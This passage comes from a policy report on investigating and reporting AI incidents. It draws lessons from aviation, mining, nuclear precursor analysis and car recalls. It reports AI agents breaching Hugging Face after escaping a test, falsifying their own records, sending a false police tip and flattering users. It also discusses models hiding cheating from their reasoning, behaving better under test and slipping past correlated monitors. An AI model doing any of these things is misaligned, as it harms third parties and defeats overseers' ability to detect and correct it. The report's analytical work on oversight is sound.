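To find out, an investigator first needs the activity logs, which record all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. For the false police tip, these would show whether the model treated the form as a harmless exercise or understood that a detective might read it. The written reasoning is valuable evidence, but it doesn't always accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Developers can also make this evidence less reliable by penalising a model in training for writing about cheating, because the model may then learn to cheat without writing about it.

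Second, investigators need documentation of the system, including the exact model version and a log of recent changes. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem. It could not have formed that hypothesis without a record of the changes.

Investigators also need records of the tools the agent used, because the agent's log may be incomplete. An agent that shops through a browser may record what was on the screen but not whether the user had accepted terms in an earlier session.

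Finally, investigators need to be able to rerun the system with the same model version, settings and surroundings. Agents behave partly at random, so a single rerun proves little. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, the first rerun will almost certainly not show the problem. With enough runs, investigators can change one condition at a time, such as the wording of an instruction, and see which change stops the misbehaviour.

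Developers have to keep these records before they know whether they will need them. In 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed with some customers to store nothing. The false police tip came from Anthropic's own tests, and the records still existed after 72 days. If a customer's agent had sent it, a 30-day limit could have erased the evidence six weeks before anyone looked. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers store records for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and keep records longer for risky uses such as handling money. Longer storage increases the risk to privacy, since the logs contain people's private conversations.

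By this standard, the investigators at OpenAI had most of the activity logs and part of the documentation. They depended on OpenAI's staff for infrastructure data, and they could not rerun anything with the model that mattered most.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains two sets of reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Separate duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's law covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, according to METR (2026). The federal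 government has so far added guidance, a set of practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in October 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | Investigation | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread violation | Not covered | The company must investigate | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
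| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; the code of practice also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Mostly not covered | The code asks the company for a root cause analysis | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or injury | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer | No independent investigation | 1 January 2026 |
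| New York RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours | As in California | No independent investigation | 1 January 2027 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No legal trigger | No legal deadline | No legal duty | No legal duty | Issued October 2026 |

The dates for Article 73 are later than the original August 2026 date because EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Once the article applies, a company will have to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later analysis of an incident's cause, a requirement similar to those in crash investigations.

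The deadlines differ widely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares a larger set of frameworks and finds that some set one deadline while others set several, depending on severity. New York's 72-hour deadline will get news to officials sooner than California's 15-day deadline, as METR notes, but a company can report only what it knows by then. For learning, it matters more that the reporting period generally starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. None of these deadlines would have shortened the 72 days during which Anthropic did not know about the false tip.

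A short deadline also achieves little if the report contains almost no information. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. That is about as much as a newspaper could provide, and too little to identify a cause.

California's weak coverage of near misses was deliberate. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an amendment to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Officials may also learn of dangers from employees who assess these risks, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report a danger (CalMatters, 2025). Aviation similarly protects pilots who report near misses, but California's approach depends on employees deciding to bypass their employer. Under the text that the California Legislature enacted, large developers must also provide an anonymous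 internal channel for employees who believe "in good faith" that the company's activities pose such a danger.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". His office later told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

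Arnold and Llerena, both lawyers, are less certain. Three of the four categories plainly do not apply, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

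They argue that the agents may have deceived OpenAI, although in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Any deception arguably fell outside the purpose of the test, which was to measure hacking in a closed environment. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a theft of data with limited financial cost is far less serious than mass death.

The evidence on the first condition has changed since Snow told the legislature that the breach fell below the threshold. Sixteen days later, on 26 August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched how to falsify their own records and had succeeded in small ways. This does not settle the legal question, since the third condition remains doubtful. But it illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, which is that a company or an official has to know whether a model was deceptive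 to decide whether anyone must report the incident. Three outsiders spent six days with more than a thousand transcripts to find this out.

New York's act, which was not yet in force, defines a critical safety incident in the same words, and so does a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The same doubts would therefore arise under both laws.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Article 73 would not have required this, because a hacking test is not a high-risk use and the article does not yet apply in practice. OpenAI more likely sent the notice under the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties clearly cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, but it is less clear whether they cover an unreleased prototype in an internal test, and the notice does not prove that they do. Even after a notice, EU rules do not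 require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with other companies.

The most informative AI incident of the year led to one notification, to the EU, and may not have created a clear legal duty to report in the United States. The details came from voluntary disclosure. A company could try to keep a similar breach quiet unless the victim noticed it, as Hugging Face did.

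### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published its brief on 18 September. Its author, Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Require companies to report near misses as well as harm.
2. Cover incidents that happen during training, testing and internal use. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic described above all happened there, out of customers' sight.
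3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that access no longer depends on an invitation.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting "safe harbors", which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of what they report.
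7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The third and seventh would change the most. OpenAI's outside investigators could not examine management, and nobody outside the company has a duty to check whether its remedies work. Checking remedies was also the weak point of the Dutch organisations that Drupsteen and colleagues surveyed.

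The first recommendation is harder to put into practice than it looks. Aviation can define a close encounter by the distance between two aircraft, although the FAA had no standard measure even for that. Distance has no equivalent when an agent reads a file it should not have opened. A narrow definition would repeat California's problem, while a broad one could overwhelm a small state office with reports of trivial misbehaviour.

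One solution is to separate recording from reporting. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and submit only the most serious to a deeper, independent investigation of why the agents acted as they did. METR had already documented dozens of other cases across the major developers. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard, and would let regulators adjust what must be reported. They would also allow periodic reports for events that need no immediate response. Under such a system, the visa applications might appear in a quarterly summary, while the attack on Hugging Face would need its own report.

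*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries. It looks at who submits and receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. It treats compulsory reporting above a threshold and voluntary reporting below it as parts of one system, as aviation does.

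Companies can share lessons without waiting for a law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, argues that managing dangers such as loss of control depends on getting timely information to people who can act on it. The industry's SAFE exchange is meant to help with this. Through an exchange, a developer could warn a competitor within hours that agents in tests were contacting each other, and engineers may speak more freely to other engineers than to a regulator. But a company in Hugging Face's position would benefit only if a member passed the warning on, and the public cannot see whether members acted on what they heard.

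### Candid reports and the risk of lawsuits

McGregor's point that a careful investigation can become evidence against the company also applies to public disclosures. OpenAI's disclosures led to official inquiries, and a company that had said less might have faced fewer questions. Arnold and Llerena observe that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. Badly designed reporting duties can also discourage companies from investigating. If a company must report only what it finds in a risk assessment but has no duty to do the assessment properly, it has a reason not to look very hard.

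*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts the legal options for harm by AI agents into three types. Ordinary liability (the stick) lets victims sue for compensation, which gives companies a reason to be careful. Immunity (the carrot) protects a company from lawsuits if it accepts conditions such as outside audits and disclosure. A no-fault scheme (the net) pays victims quickly without requiring proof of who was to blame.

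GovAI's safe harbour is an incentive to report, and the steady flow of reports from pilots with limited immunity suggests it might work. But the comparison is imperfect because a pilot is an individual reporting her own mistake, and she has a strong reason to avoid another since she is on the aircraft. A company might treat immunity as permission to run tests it would otherwise have considered too risky, and the harm would fall on another firm, such as Hugging Face.

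A narrower protection would cover the report but not the conduct it describes, as US law already does for the NTSB's reports on air crashes. Hugging Face could then still sue OpenAI over the breach but could not use OpenAI's report to the regulator as evidence. This would be fair only if the victim had another way to get the facts, and in an AI case nearly all of them are in the developer's logs. The rule would therefore have to leave the logs open to the courts, which would give companies a reason to keep fewer logs unless the law also specified what they must preserve.

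## How much can be learned when events are rare

Investigators may have only one case of the worst AI harms to study, or none, so regulators have to judge the danger from smaller failures, tests and years without a disaster. Years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. Regulators can learn much more from smaller failures and tests if these share causes with the disasters they want to prevent.

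### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a surgeon has done 300 operations without once cutting a bile duct by mistake. If the risk in each operation is p, the probability of n operations without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

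Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n trials without an event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. The surgeon's clean record is therefore compatible with a risk of up to 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded doctors of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many surgeons were claiming to have had no deaths or complications in keyhole operations.

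The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, which can be far above the true risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance tells drug firms to use the rule for some side effects discovered only after approval, so a side effect that nobody saw in the trials can look more common than it is. Like Gans's model, the rule assumes that somebody would have noticed the event had it occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they interpret a count of zero.

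Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no more deadly, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles, or 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the ceiling after one event is about 4.7/n.

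Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. If driverless cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars, and even longer if the cars were safer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Commercial driverless fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars, which shortens the wait, but the public is riding in them while the evidence builds up.

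### Twenty quiet years

One expert might put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. Twenty years then pass without a catastrophe. The probability of this was 0.99²⁰, or 82%, if the first expert is right, and 0.999²⁰, or 98%, if the second is right. The quiet years favour the lower estimate by only 1.2 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 55%.

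If one estimate puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, it would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. The difference matters a great deal because, over a century, the higher estimate implies a 63% chance of catastrophe and the lower one implies less than 10%.

With so little data, the conclusion depends mostly on the analyst's initial beliefs, called the prior. An analyst who initially treats every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely will, after twenty years without an incident, estimate next year's risk at 1/22, or 4.5%. Another standard prior, also considered neutral, gives 2.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results in this way, and that deliberately cautious figures can cause problems in later calculations. It recommends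 putting all available information into the prior and being candid about the remaining uncertainty.

For AI, that information might include what models can do, how well safeguards have held and what experts forecast. People who disagree about the risk of losing control over AI can therefore look at the same record of few or no incidents and keep their opinions without making a mathematical error.

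### When one event outweighs all the others

Scalds from a faulty kettle are roughly similar in severity, so an engineer has a good idea of the average after a few hundred cases. Other losses, such as those from wars and epidemics, have a heavy tail, meaning that rare extreme events make up a large share of the total harm.

Suppose that every event of some kind kills at least one person, and that events become ten times rarer each time the death toll rises a hundredfold. One event in ten then kills at least 100 people, one in a hundred kills at least 10,000, and one in a thousand kills at least a million. The first hundred events would typically kill about 35,000 people in all. A single later event could kill a million, almost thirty times as many. A regulator who estimated the danger from the average of the first hundred would probably get a figure far too low, and could not tell this from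 the data.

Nobody knows whether AI harms have a tail like this. One reason to suspect they do is that a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy, so many failures could happen at once. If they do, counting incidents would be a poor way to estimate total harm, because most of it might come from an event that has not yet happened.

### Why the evidence expires

All these calculations assume that the risk stays the same from one trial to the next. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the argument about driverless miles holds only if neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

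The rule of three assumes that the risk per task stays constant, but an AI developer can change that risk several times a year by releasing new models. If one model completes a million tasks without a catastrophe, the rule gives an upper bound on the risk of three in a million per task. After 10,000 such tasks with its successor, the bound is three in 10,000, a hundred times higher, unless the developer can show that the old evidence still applies. Some of it usually will, since successive models often share much of their training data and safeguards. But developers usually release a new model because it is more capable, and that added ability is also a reason to doubt that the old record applies. The risk can also change without a new model, for example when a company gives an existing one access to bank accounts.

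The tasks also have to be independent, and the tasks of the agents in the Hugging Face breach were not. If agents can influence one another, a thousand runs may provide little more evidence than one.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

When disasters are too rare to provide useful statistics, safety managers can count smaller accidents instead. Much of the case for doing so goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied about 50,000 US workplace incidents. He concluded in the 1930s that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents with no injury. Safety managers drew these ratios as a triangle with major injuries at the top, and many inferred that reducing the incidents at the base would also reduce major injuries.

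*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) summarises the objections to Heinrich's ratio. His original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio, and a later study in healthcare found no fixed ratio. Fred Manuele's more serious objection is that fatal accidents often have different causes from minor ones and may occur without any minor ones first. A refinery could prevent every sprained ankle without making an explosion less likely. Research on whether the causes are similar has produced mixed results.

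Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They looked at whether a mine that had more incidents of a given kind in one year was more likely to have a fatal accident in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. The table shows how much one additional incident multiplied the odds of a fatal accident the following year.

| Additional incident | Odds multiplied by | After adjusting for hours worked and other incidents |
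|---|---:|---:|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent link disappears after the adjustment, largely because big mines have more accidents of every kind. A real but much weaker link remains for disabling injuries and, less intuitively, for events that hurt nobody. One explanation is that mines must report events without injuries only if they are of certain kinds, such as roof falls, fires and gas explosions, which could easily have killed someone, unlike a strained back. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up study, also concluded that lesser incidents can predict later deaths at the same mine, but with important caveats.

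This is only suggestive evidence that the link holds within one type of hazard, because the study did not match each death to earlier incidents with the same cause. The 2005 explosion at a Texas City refinery shows more directly what can happen when managers watch the wrong type of incident.

On 23 March 2005, workers at the BP refinery were restarting a unit when a tower overflowed. Flammable liquid escaped through a stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the investigation report by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), records that in July 2004 staff at the site had told a senior executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that safety performance in early 2005 might also be the best ever.

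Other figures were getting worse. Leaks and other releases from pipes and vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase of 52%. BP tracked this number but, according to the CSB, did not manage it. In 2003 the refinery stopped counting completed process-safety tasks towards bonuses, and the share of these tasks that staff completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Consultants who surveyed the workforce reported that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe.

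The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, had also paid less attention to rare catastrophes because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, according to the board's finding quoted by CBS News.

The leaks at Texas City were also small incidents, and they did give warning. The injury rate misled managers because it mostly measured a different hazard. Similarly, a fall in the number of offensive chatbot replies would be weak evidence about whether AI agents are getting better at escaping from a test environment.

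### How the US nuclear regulator analyses precursors

A precursor is a partial failure that forms part of a possible path to a serious accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close each one came to damaging a reactor's core. Outside reviewers had recommended analysing precursors in 1978, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the process:

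1. Power plants send the NRC reports of events that the law requires them to disclose.
2. The Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports against a list of criteria, such as the loss of outside electricity or the failure of a safety system. About 85% drop out.
3. An analyst uses simple calculations to rule out more of them.
4. For the rest, the analyst adjusts a computer model of that particular plant to match what had failed, and calculates the probability that the event would have led to core damage.
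5. Colleagues check the result, and the plant has 30 days to comment on any event that the analyst classes as a precursor.

An event is generally a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and a "significant precursor" if it is at least one in a thousand. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how the calculation works. A storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity, which it needs for cooling. The plant has two diesel generators, and each fails one time in 50. If both fail, the crew restores power in time on nine occasions out of ten. The probability that the storm leads to core damage is

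0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004

Now suppose that one generator was in pieces for maintenance when the storm hit. The other started normally, and the reactor was never short of power. The analyst sets the first generator's probability of failure to 1. The second generator keeps its 0.02, because the fact that it worked this time does not show that it always would. The result is

1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

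This makes the storm a significant precursor, fifty times as dangerous as it would have been with both generators available. The NRC gave the same value to a real loss of outside power at the Catawba 2 reactor in 1996, when a faulty breaker cut off one generator's supply for almost two and a half hours.

If no emergency occurs while a generator is broken, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted. Suppose storms cut the power once every 25 years and the generator was broken for three months. The chance of a power cut in that time was 0.04 × 0.25, or 1%. The fault therefore added 0.01 × (0.002 − 0.00004), or about 0.00002, to the probability of core damage, which still makes it a precursor, though not a significant one.

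Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is valid only if the generators fail independently. If a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, stopped both on one occasion in 500, the first calculation would give 0.00024, six times the original result. A shared fault occurred at the Kewaunee plant in 1975, when resin beads from a single leak clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps.

Nuclear plants submitted 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening left 24 candidates. Nine were precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth. The programme found 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

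Precursors can reveal changes that a count of accidents would miss. The probabilities that the NRC lists for significant precursors from 1973 to 1979 add up to about 0.96, which implies roughly one accident with core damage, and one occurred, at Three Mile Island. The probabilities from 1980 onwards total only about 0.06, and no American commercial reactor has suffered core damage since 1979. The drop from one accident to none would by itself be weak evidence of improvement, but the fall in the total from 0.96 to 0.06 is much stronger evidence if the plant models are roughly right.

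One accident is too few to confirm that they are. Two events also account for 0.7 of the earlier total. One was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The NRC puts the probability that it would have led to core damage at 40%.

The Three Mile Island accident had a precursor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators prevented serious damage. Eighteen months later the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators misunderstood what was happening and part of the core melted. The NRC now rates the Davis-Besse event a significant precursor, but at the time it had no programme for identifying such events.

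### How people interpret near misses

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argue that organisations can learn from very few events by studying a single event in great detail, from several points of view, or by imagining how it might have gone differently. What happened was only one of many possible outcomes, so near misses and hypothetical cases also provide information about the risk. The essay, which reasons from examples rather than from an experiment, also discusses how staff may draw the wrong lesson even from a clear near miss. An organisation can interpret a narrowly avoided collision between aircraft either as proof that a collision is likely or as proof that its safeguards work.

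In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the history of orbital rocket launches since 1957 to test whether an organisation's past successes and failures predicted the outcome of its next launch. Organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and what they learned from failures lasted longer. How much they learned from a failure also depended on its severity.

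The study is encouraging for technologies that can fail repeatedly without ending the programme. Rockets fail often and visibly, so launch organisations had many failures to learn from. The study is less encouraging about dangers that have not yet caused a failure, because organisations then have only successes and near misses to learn from. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank and hit a booster rocket, and NASA kept flying. In January 2003, foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members.

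Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked participants, including NASA staff, to evaluate the manager of a fictional spacecraft project who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the mission survived by luck as when it succeeded, and much lower when it failed.

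In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive when a severe storm was likely. All of them knew that a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Some also learned that the rover had already come through several storms undamaged. About three quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. The near misses made participants more comfortable with the risk but gave them no good reason to take it, since everyone already knew the probability of damage.

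The experiments used imaginary missions, so they cannot show how often professionals make this mistake when real lives are at stake. But their results are consistent with how the managers at Reagan National Airport behaved before the 2025 collision. Precursor analysis guards against the mistake by requiring the analyst to include the surviving generator's chance of failure in the calculation.

### Which AI tests and near misses are informative?

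Nuclear analysts can calculate how close a plant came to disaster because they know how it is built and have decades of data on how often its pumps and valves fail. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI catastrophe, so the first step is to propose a sequence of events that could lead to one. In one possible sequence leading to a loss of control, an AI system pursues an aim its operators did not intend, escapes its containment, avoids detection, prevents its operators from switching it off and gains enough resources to do lasting damage.

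An analyst can then ask how far along the path an incident went. The Hugging Face breach included an escape from containment, but OpenAI could presumably still have switched the agents off. An agent that deletes files through a misunderstanding has not started down the path. The path to an AI-assisted biological attack consists of obtaining knowledge, acquiring materials, making the pathogen and releasing it. Testing whether a chatbot answers dangerous questions covers only the first step. Researchers can cover more of the path by having novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help.

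A proposed path is only a hypothesis, but researchers can test parts of it. For example, they can rerun a simulation with clearer instructions to help show whether an agent that bypassed a restriction was merely confused. They can also train a model to stop one minor form of misconduct and check whether more serious forms become rarer in other tests, which would suggest a common cause.

Developers could also repeat the mining study with AI models. They would check whether models that exceeded their permissions more often in tests also caused serious incidents more often in real use, after adjusting for how much people used each model. The study could not include catastrophes, but it could show whether minor failures predict moderately serious ones. If they do not, there is little reason to expect them to predict catastrophes.

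Testing can put a ceiling on a rare risk with far fewer trials than waiting for incidents in real use. Suppose that a dangerous situation, such as an agent finding an administrator's password, arises once in a million tasks. A developer could simulate the situation 3,000 times. If the agent never misused the password, the rule of three would put the risk of misuse at no more than one in 1,000 in that situation, and no more than one in a billion per task. Establishing the same ceiling from real use would take three billion tasks without misuse. But the calculation covers only the situations that the developer thought of, and it assumes that the agent behaves in the simulation as it would in reality.

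That last assumption is doubtful for recent models, which, unlike a diesel generator, may behave better when they are being tested. Developers and independent testers have found that models can often tell a test from real use, sometimes state in their written reasoning that they are probably in a test, and in some experiments behave better when they have recognised one.

A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model commits no sabotage in 10,000 tests, but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1,000 tests provide evidence about real use, so the ceiling on the estimated rate of sabotage rises from three in 10,000 to three in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the tests provide no evidence about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. Researchers can make tests more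 realistic, for example by building them from records of real tasks, but they also need to measure how often the model still recognises them.

Safeguards for AI may also share faults, as the clogged pumps did. If two monitoring systems each miss one dangerous action in 100, and their errors are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. If both run on similar models, the second might miss 90% of what the first misses, and together they would miss about one in 110. An AI system trying to avoid detection might look for the kind of action that both monitors miss.

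Near misses in real use are valuable partly because they happen outside tests. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although established high-risk industries collect them routinely. Without reliable failure rates, an analyst could not yet assign a probability to an AI near miss the way the NRC does. But a developer could record which safeguards failed, which held, and whether the ones that held were designed for that purpose. By that standard, the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police was a close call, because no safeguard designed to stop such a tip did so.

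## Correcting products already in use: motor vehicles and AI systems

Finding the cause of a harm protects people only if someone then changes the product, and by then millions of copies may be in use. A carmaker has to persuade each owner to visit a dealer, while a company that runs its software on its own servers can change it for everybody overnight. Driverless cars are both motor vehicles and AI systems. Companies must report these cars' crashes and correct their faults under an old law on car recalls.

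### How US car safety regulation began

Before 1966 the US government set almost no safety standards for private cars, and most public campaigns blamed drivers for crashes. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that manufacturers knew how to make crashes more survivable but had chosen not to. In the first chapter, he wrote that the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension could make drivers lose control. General Motors hired detectives to look into Nader's private life, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law in September 1966.

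A 1972 government study concluded that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars, so Nader may have been wrong about it. But his broader argument about making crashes survivable proved sound, and the standards that followed did not depend on the Corvair.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now enforces the act. It writes performance standards for equipment such as brakes and seat belts. Unlike a drug company, a carmaker needs no approval before it sells a new model. It certifies that the car meets the standards, and NHTSA may test the car later. NHTSA also keeps a census of fatal crashes going back to 1975, collects complaints from drivers and investigates possible defects. If a car has a safety defect, the maker must tell the owners and, under a 1974 amendment, repair it free of charge.

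### How many lives safer cars have saved

American roads had about 5.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, a fall of 80%.

Changes to cars account for only part of that fall. Kahane (2015), in the NHTSA study *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, examined the death rate of people travelling in cars and light trucks, which fell from 4.26 per 100 million miles in 1960 to 0.82 in 2012. Vehicle technology, including the greater use of seat belts, cut the risk by 56%. Everything else, such as better roads, less drunk driving, faster ambulances and an older population, cut it by 57%. Together they cut it by 81%, because the remaining fractions multiply (0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19). Kahane estimates that the technology saved 613,501 lives over the period, 27,621 of them in 2012.

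The estimate is based on 82 evaluations that NHTSA had published since 1975. Most compared crashes of vehicles built just before and just after a model received a piece of equipment. To show how the results combine, Kahane takes 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have reduced the deaths to 879. Adding fastened three-point belts would have reduced them to 510, and adding airbags as well, to 381. NHTSA thus checked whether its remedies worked, which the Dutch organisations in Drupsteen's survey often neglected to do.

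The total of 613,501 lives saved measures the effect of the technology, which is larger than the effect of regulation. Kahane counts equipment that carmakers fitted before any standard required it, and some that no standard ever required. It is therefore still unknown how many of these people would have died without the 1966 act.

Vehicle safety improved slowly at first because new standards took effect only as people replaced their cars. The first federal standards applied to cars built from 1968, but in 1975 the average vehicle on the road was still less than 10% safer than one from 1955. The only abrupt gain came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws prompted millions of people to wear the seat belts already in their cars.

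### Did safer cars make people drive worse?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new standards had saved no lives overall. He reasoned that drivers in safer cars are less likely to be hurt when driving fast, so some will drive faster and more pedestrians will be hurt. He projected death rates from the trend before 1966 and found that the actual rates up to 1972 were close to the projection.

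Critics replied that the result depended on how Peltzman set up his comparison. Leon Robertson, for instance, objected that Peltzman had grouped motorcyclists with pedestrians at a time when motorcycling was growing for reasons unrelated to safer cars. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later studied state seat-belt laws and found that belts reduced deaths overall. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people more. Kahane's figures also suggest that so few cars had the new equipment by 1972 that even a very effective standard would hardly have shown up in national death rates.

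However, Kahane's total cannot refute Peltzman by itself. It is an estimate of how many more people would have died without the equipment in the crashes that happened. If belts had led people to take more risks and crash more often, the total would include some people saved by belts in crashes that would not have happened without them. Drivers probably do offset a little of the benefit by taking more risks, but the evidence since 1975 is against the claim that they offset all of it.

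Users of AI could react the same way. If a developer removes a chatbot's most obvious errors, people may stop checking its answers, and halving the error rate would then reduce the harm by less than half.

### From standards to recalls

Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), found that NHTSA had largely moved from writing standards to ordering recalls by the mid-1970s. They attributed much of this shift to the courts. To defend a new standard, the agency had to show that it was practicable, that it would improve safety and that the test was objective. In 1972 an appeals court sent back a rule on automatic crash protection, which would have led to airbags, because the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough. Recalls were easier to defend because the agency only had to show that a part was failing in a significant number of cars. Judges were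 comfortable with such cases, which resembled ordinary disputes over faulty products.

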